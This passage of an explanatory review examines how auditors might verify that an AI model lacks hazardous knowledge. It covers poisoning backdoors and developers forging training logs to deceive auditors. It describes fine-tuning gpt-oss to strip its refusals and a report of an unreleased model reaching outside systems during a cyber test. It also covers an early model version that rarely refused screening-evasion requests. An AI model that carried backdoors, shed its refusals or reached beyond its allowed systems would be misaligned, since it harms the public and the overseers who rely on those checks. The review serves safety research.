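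*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the threat further. Suppose an attacker can influence a model only by labelling some of its training examples according to a secret rule. If the model learns the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn this way.

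Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. Both stayed at chance when the secret was chosen so that finding it meant solving a hard cryptographic problem.

The defender in this argument already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, but an auditor may have none. Reconstructing a rule from examples is also a different task from detecting a backdoor. The biggest limit for certification is that the argument doesn't cover attackers who write to the weights directly or choose the random numbers. A developer can do either, so the argument offers no reassurance about a developer who wants to deceive the auditor, though it offers some about outsiders who slip documents into a web-sized training set.

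### Checking the training records

Training records, unlike weights, can support a claim that certain documents were never in the training data. One such record, called a proof of learning, logs the batches used and the parameters saved during training. An auditor picks a saved set of parameters, reruns the next step on the logged batch, and compares the result with the next saved set.

Thudi and colleagues point out that a developer who owns the log can forge it by replacing each batch that contains the unwanted document with a clean batch that has nearly the same effect. The match doesn't have to be exact, because the auditor has to allow for small differences between machines. Computers round after every addition, so the order of operations slightly changes the result.

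Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured those differences and found that the errors left by existing forging methods were often several orders of magnitude larger. An auditor who sets the tolerance at the level of real hardware noise would therefore catch them. Baluta and colleagues had earlier argued for no tolerance at all, which is possible if the auditor has the original hardware and software. Suliman and colleagues think perfect forgeries may exist but conjecture that finding one made of valid training examples is computationally infeasible, even for simple models.

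Other researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, a randomly drawn example has almost no chance of working as a forgery, but warns that a forger can engineer examples deliberately. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs that a developer carried out the unlearning, with defences against two known kinds of forging. On present evidence, forged logs look like a manageable problem, at least for the small models used in most of this work.

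Rerunning all of the training would take as much compute as the original run, so an auditor would check a random sample of steps. Suppose a run trains on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million, or 3.75 million steps. A manual that appears once affects a single step, and the auditor would have to rerun 95% of the steps for a 95% chance of finding it. But by the earlier rough estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 700 mentions to learn a fact. If the developer had spread 700 copies over 700 steps and forged the log for each, about 16,000 random checks, or 0.4% of the run, would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that rerunning a step exposes a swap of under 1% of its text, and that the estimate of 700 is roughly right. If so, the repetition a model needs to learn something also makes a forged record easier to catch.

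An auditor with an accurate, complete log of the training data can still wrongly conclude that knowledge is absent. The auditor has to identify hazardous documents in the log using a filter that makes mistakes. If the developer started from someone else's weights, the log also doesn't cover the knowledge those weights already contained.

Some training data also passes on things that no reader would see in it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments on subliminal learning in which researchers told one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those numbers alone, sometimes became fond of cats too. A search of the records would have found only numbers. These experiments concern preferences and habits, so they don't show that a weapon's details could pass between models this way. If the paper's title is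 right and the effect comes from LoRA adapters, it is also less of a worry for a model's original training.

### What a model can infer, and what a user can tell it

A developer could remove every document that states a fact and still leave enough evidence for the model to infer it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested this by giving five real cities made-up names, such as "City 50337", and fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on statements of how far each was from known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No statement named the real city or its country. Afterwards, the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and name its country and a common food there, without the distances in its prompt and without writing out any reasoning.

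The model had about 5,000 statements for each city, and its distance estimates for faraway cities were off by 283 kilometres on average. In two of four other tasks, models inferred a coin's bias from individual flips and a function's definition from pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task on which the team compared them. But performance was unreliable, and the model failed to learn some functions at all.

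These results show that removing explicit statements doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is absent, but they are weaker evidence that a model could reconstruct a filtered hazard. GPT-3.5's training had already covered where Paris was and what people eat there, so the model only had to link a new label to that knowledge. Filtering out a hazard removes the underlying knowledge too. The evidence also included thousands of statements about the same label, whereas evidence about a real hazard would be scattered through ordinary science under many names.

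*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends the finding. It reports that models use facts from earlier training data to draw conclusions about behaviour they see in later examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge in practical settings from harmless data that has passed a filter, and how much data that would take.

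A user can also put missing knowledge back. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that must not reason about tigers. The model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Even if the developer retrains the model from scratch without any mention of tigers, a user can ask about a big, striped cat, and the model will reason about tigers under another name. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "big" and "striped" as well, and the model would no longer understand zebras.

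Shumailov and colleagues conclude that no removal method is enough to control what a model does, because none can do better than never training on the material. They recommend filtering what users send and what the model returns. This works when a company runs its own model, but not when the model's weights are open.

The argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how much a user gains. Someone who can describe a tiger already knows most of what they could learn about it from this model. The *Deep Ignorance* tests likewise put the right abstract in the prompt. The harder case is a model that has to find the right papers by itself. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and models may too, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found no direct test of this in large models. If models do search better in fields they know, filtering protects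 against more than the tiger example suggests.

### Worst-case testing of gpt-oss

OpenAI asked how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss, rather than trying to certify that the model lacked hazardous knowledge. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI considered whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the company's High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. In biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

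Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but not the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, which cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% with little loss of ability. For biology, they then trained the model to use a web browser and to work on specialist tasks, including finding errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges with a terminal and a browser.

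The team compared the results with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below High. In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and lower on the team's other tests. It did not match human experts at debugging protocols. In separate tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and, with browsing, 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Without hints, none of the models solved any of the simulated network attacks. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, so more knowledge of hacking would probably not have helped much.

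OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached High. The company also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. OpenAI then released gpt-oss.

In training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous documents and also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues also found that gpt-oss still performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology text had not been halved. Gu and colleagues' threshold could explain this, since after the halving a model would still learn any fact that had appeared at least twice as often as it needed. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance*, however, did make a difference.

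This is a much more demanding test than most models get. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found no other leading open-weight model with published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release. The test could still have missed something. The specialist datasets were small, the tools around the model were simple, and the team didn't put the filtered-out documents back into the training data, which is what an attacker interested in knowledge would try first.

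Comparison with other models also has a weakness that better testing can't fix. If five releases in a row each score 3 points higher than the best model already available, each adds little, but together they add 15 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend assessing absolute risk as well. The existence of an equally capable rival suggests that one more release changes little, but it isn't evidence that either model is safe.

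### Arguing that a model is not capable enough

A safety case puts such evidence into an explicit argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. The simplest kind for AI is an inability argument, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as the claim that the system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries.

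Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work this out for cybersecurity in three steps:

1. The developer breaks the general claim into specific ways that harm could happen. One is that the model helps a non-expert attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice would.
2. The developer chooses tasks that stand in for each one, such as finding and exploiting planted weaknesses, and gives evidence that these tasks predict success in real attacks.
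3. Testers measure the model on those tasks, alone and in the hands of people, and show that it doesn't raise anyone to the next level of skill.

The developer has to write down the assumptions behind each step, for example that the list of harms is complete. The template also includes "defeaters", which are reasons the evidence might not support the claim. An auditor can then challenge a particular step instead of debating whether the model seems safe.

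Goemans and colleagues suggest starting with the easiest attacks, since a model that fails at those is unlikely to manage harder ones. That reasoning suits skills, which build on one another, better than facts. A model can store one obscure number from a manual without knowing the easier material around it. A safety case about knowledge would therefore need questions about rare details, along with evidence about the training data.

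An inability case is a weaker claim than any certificate of absence. The model may store thousands of hazardous facts, as long as together they don't provide serious help. This makes the case easier to support and more relevant to public safety. But it goes out of date, because better tools or a new fine-tuning method can make the same weights more capable. For new kinds of attack, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and revising the case when something new turns up. They note that a developer can't recall an open model, so the safety case for one has to cover risks further into the future.

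Developers of the strongest closed models increasingly rely on control arguments, that the safeguards around a capable model will prevent harm, instead of inability arguments. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg item, that by December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a High risk and relying on several layers of safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to deploy a High model once it has sufficiently reduced the model's risks. At the next threshold, Critical, it also requires safeguards during development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company began rewriting its rules in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test.

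SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what outside testing of such a model now involves. SecureBio received access on October 26, three weeks before the public release, and tested several versions of the same underlying model. One had no biological safeguards, which let the testers measure what the model could do separately from what it would agree to do. OpenAI had turned off only the external classifiers in another early version, which rarely refused requests to help evade screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all such requests.

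OpenAI could rely on that fix because it controls which version people use. For an open-weight model, the most important pre-release results are those from the version without safeguards.
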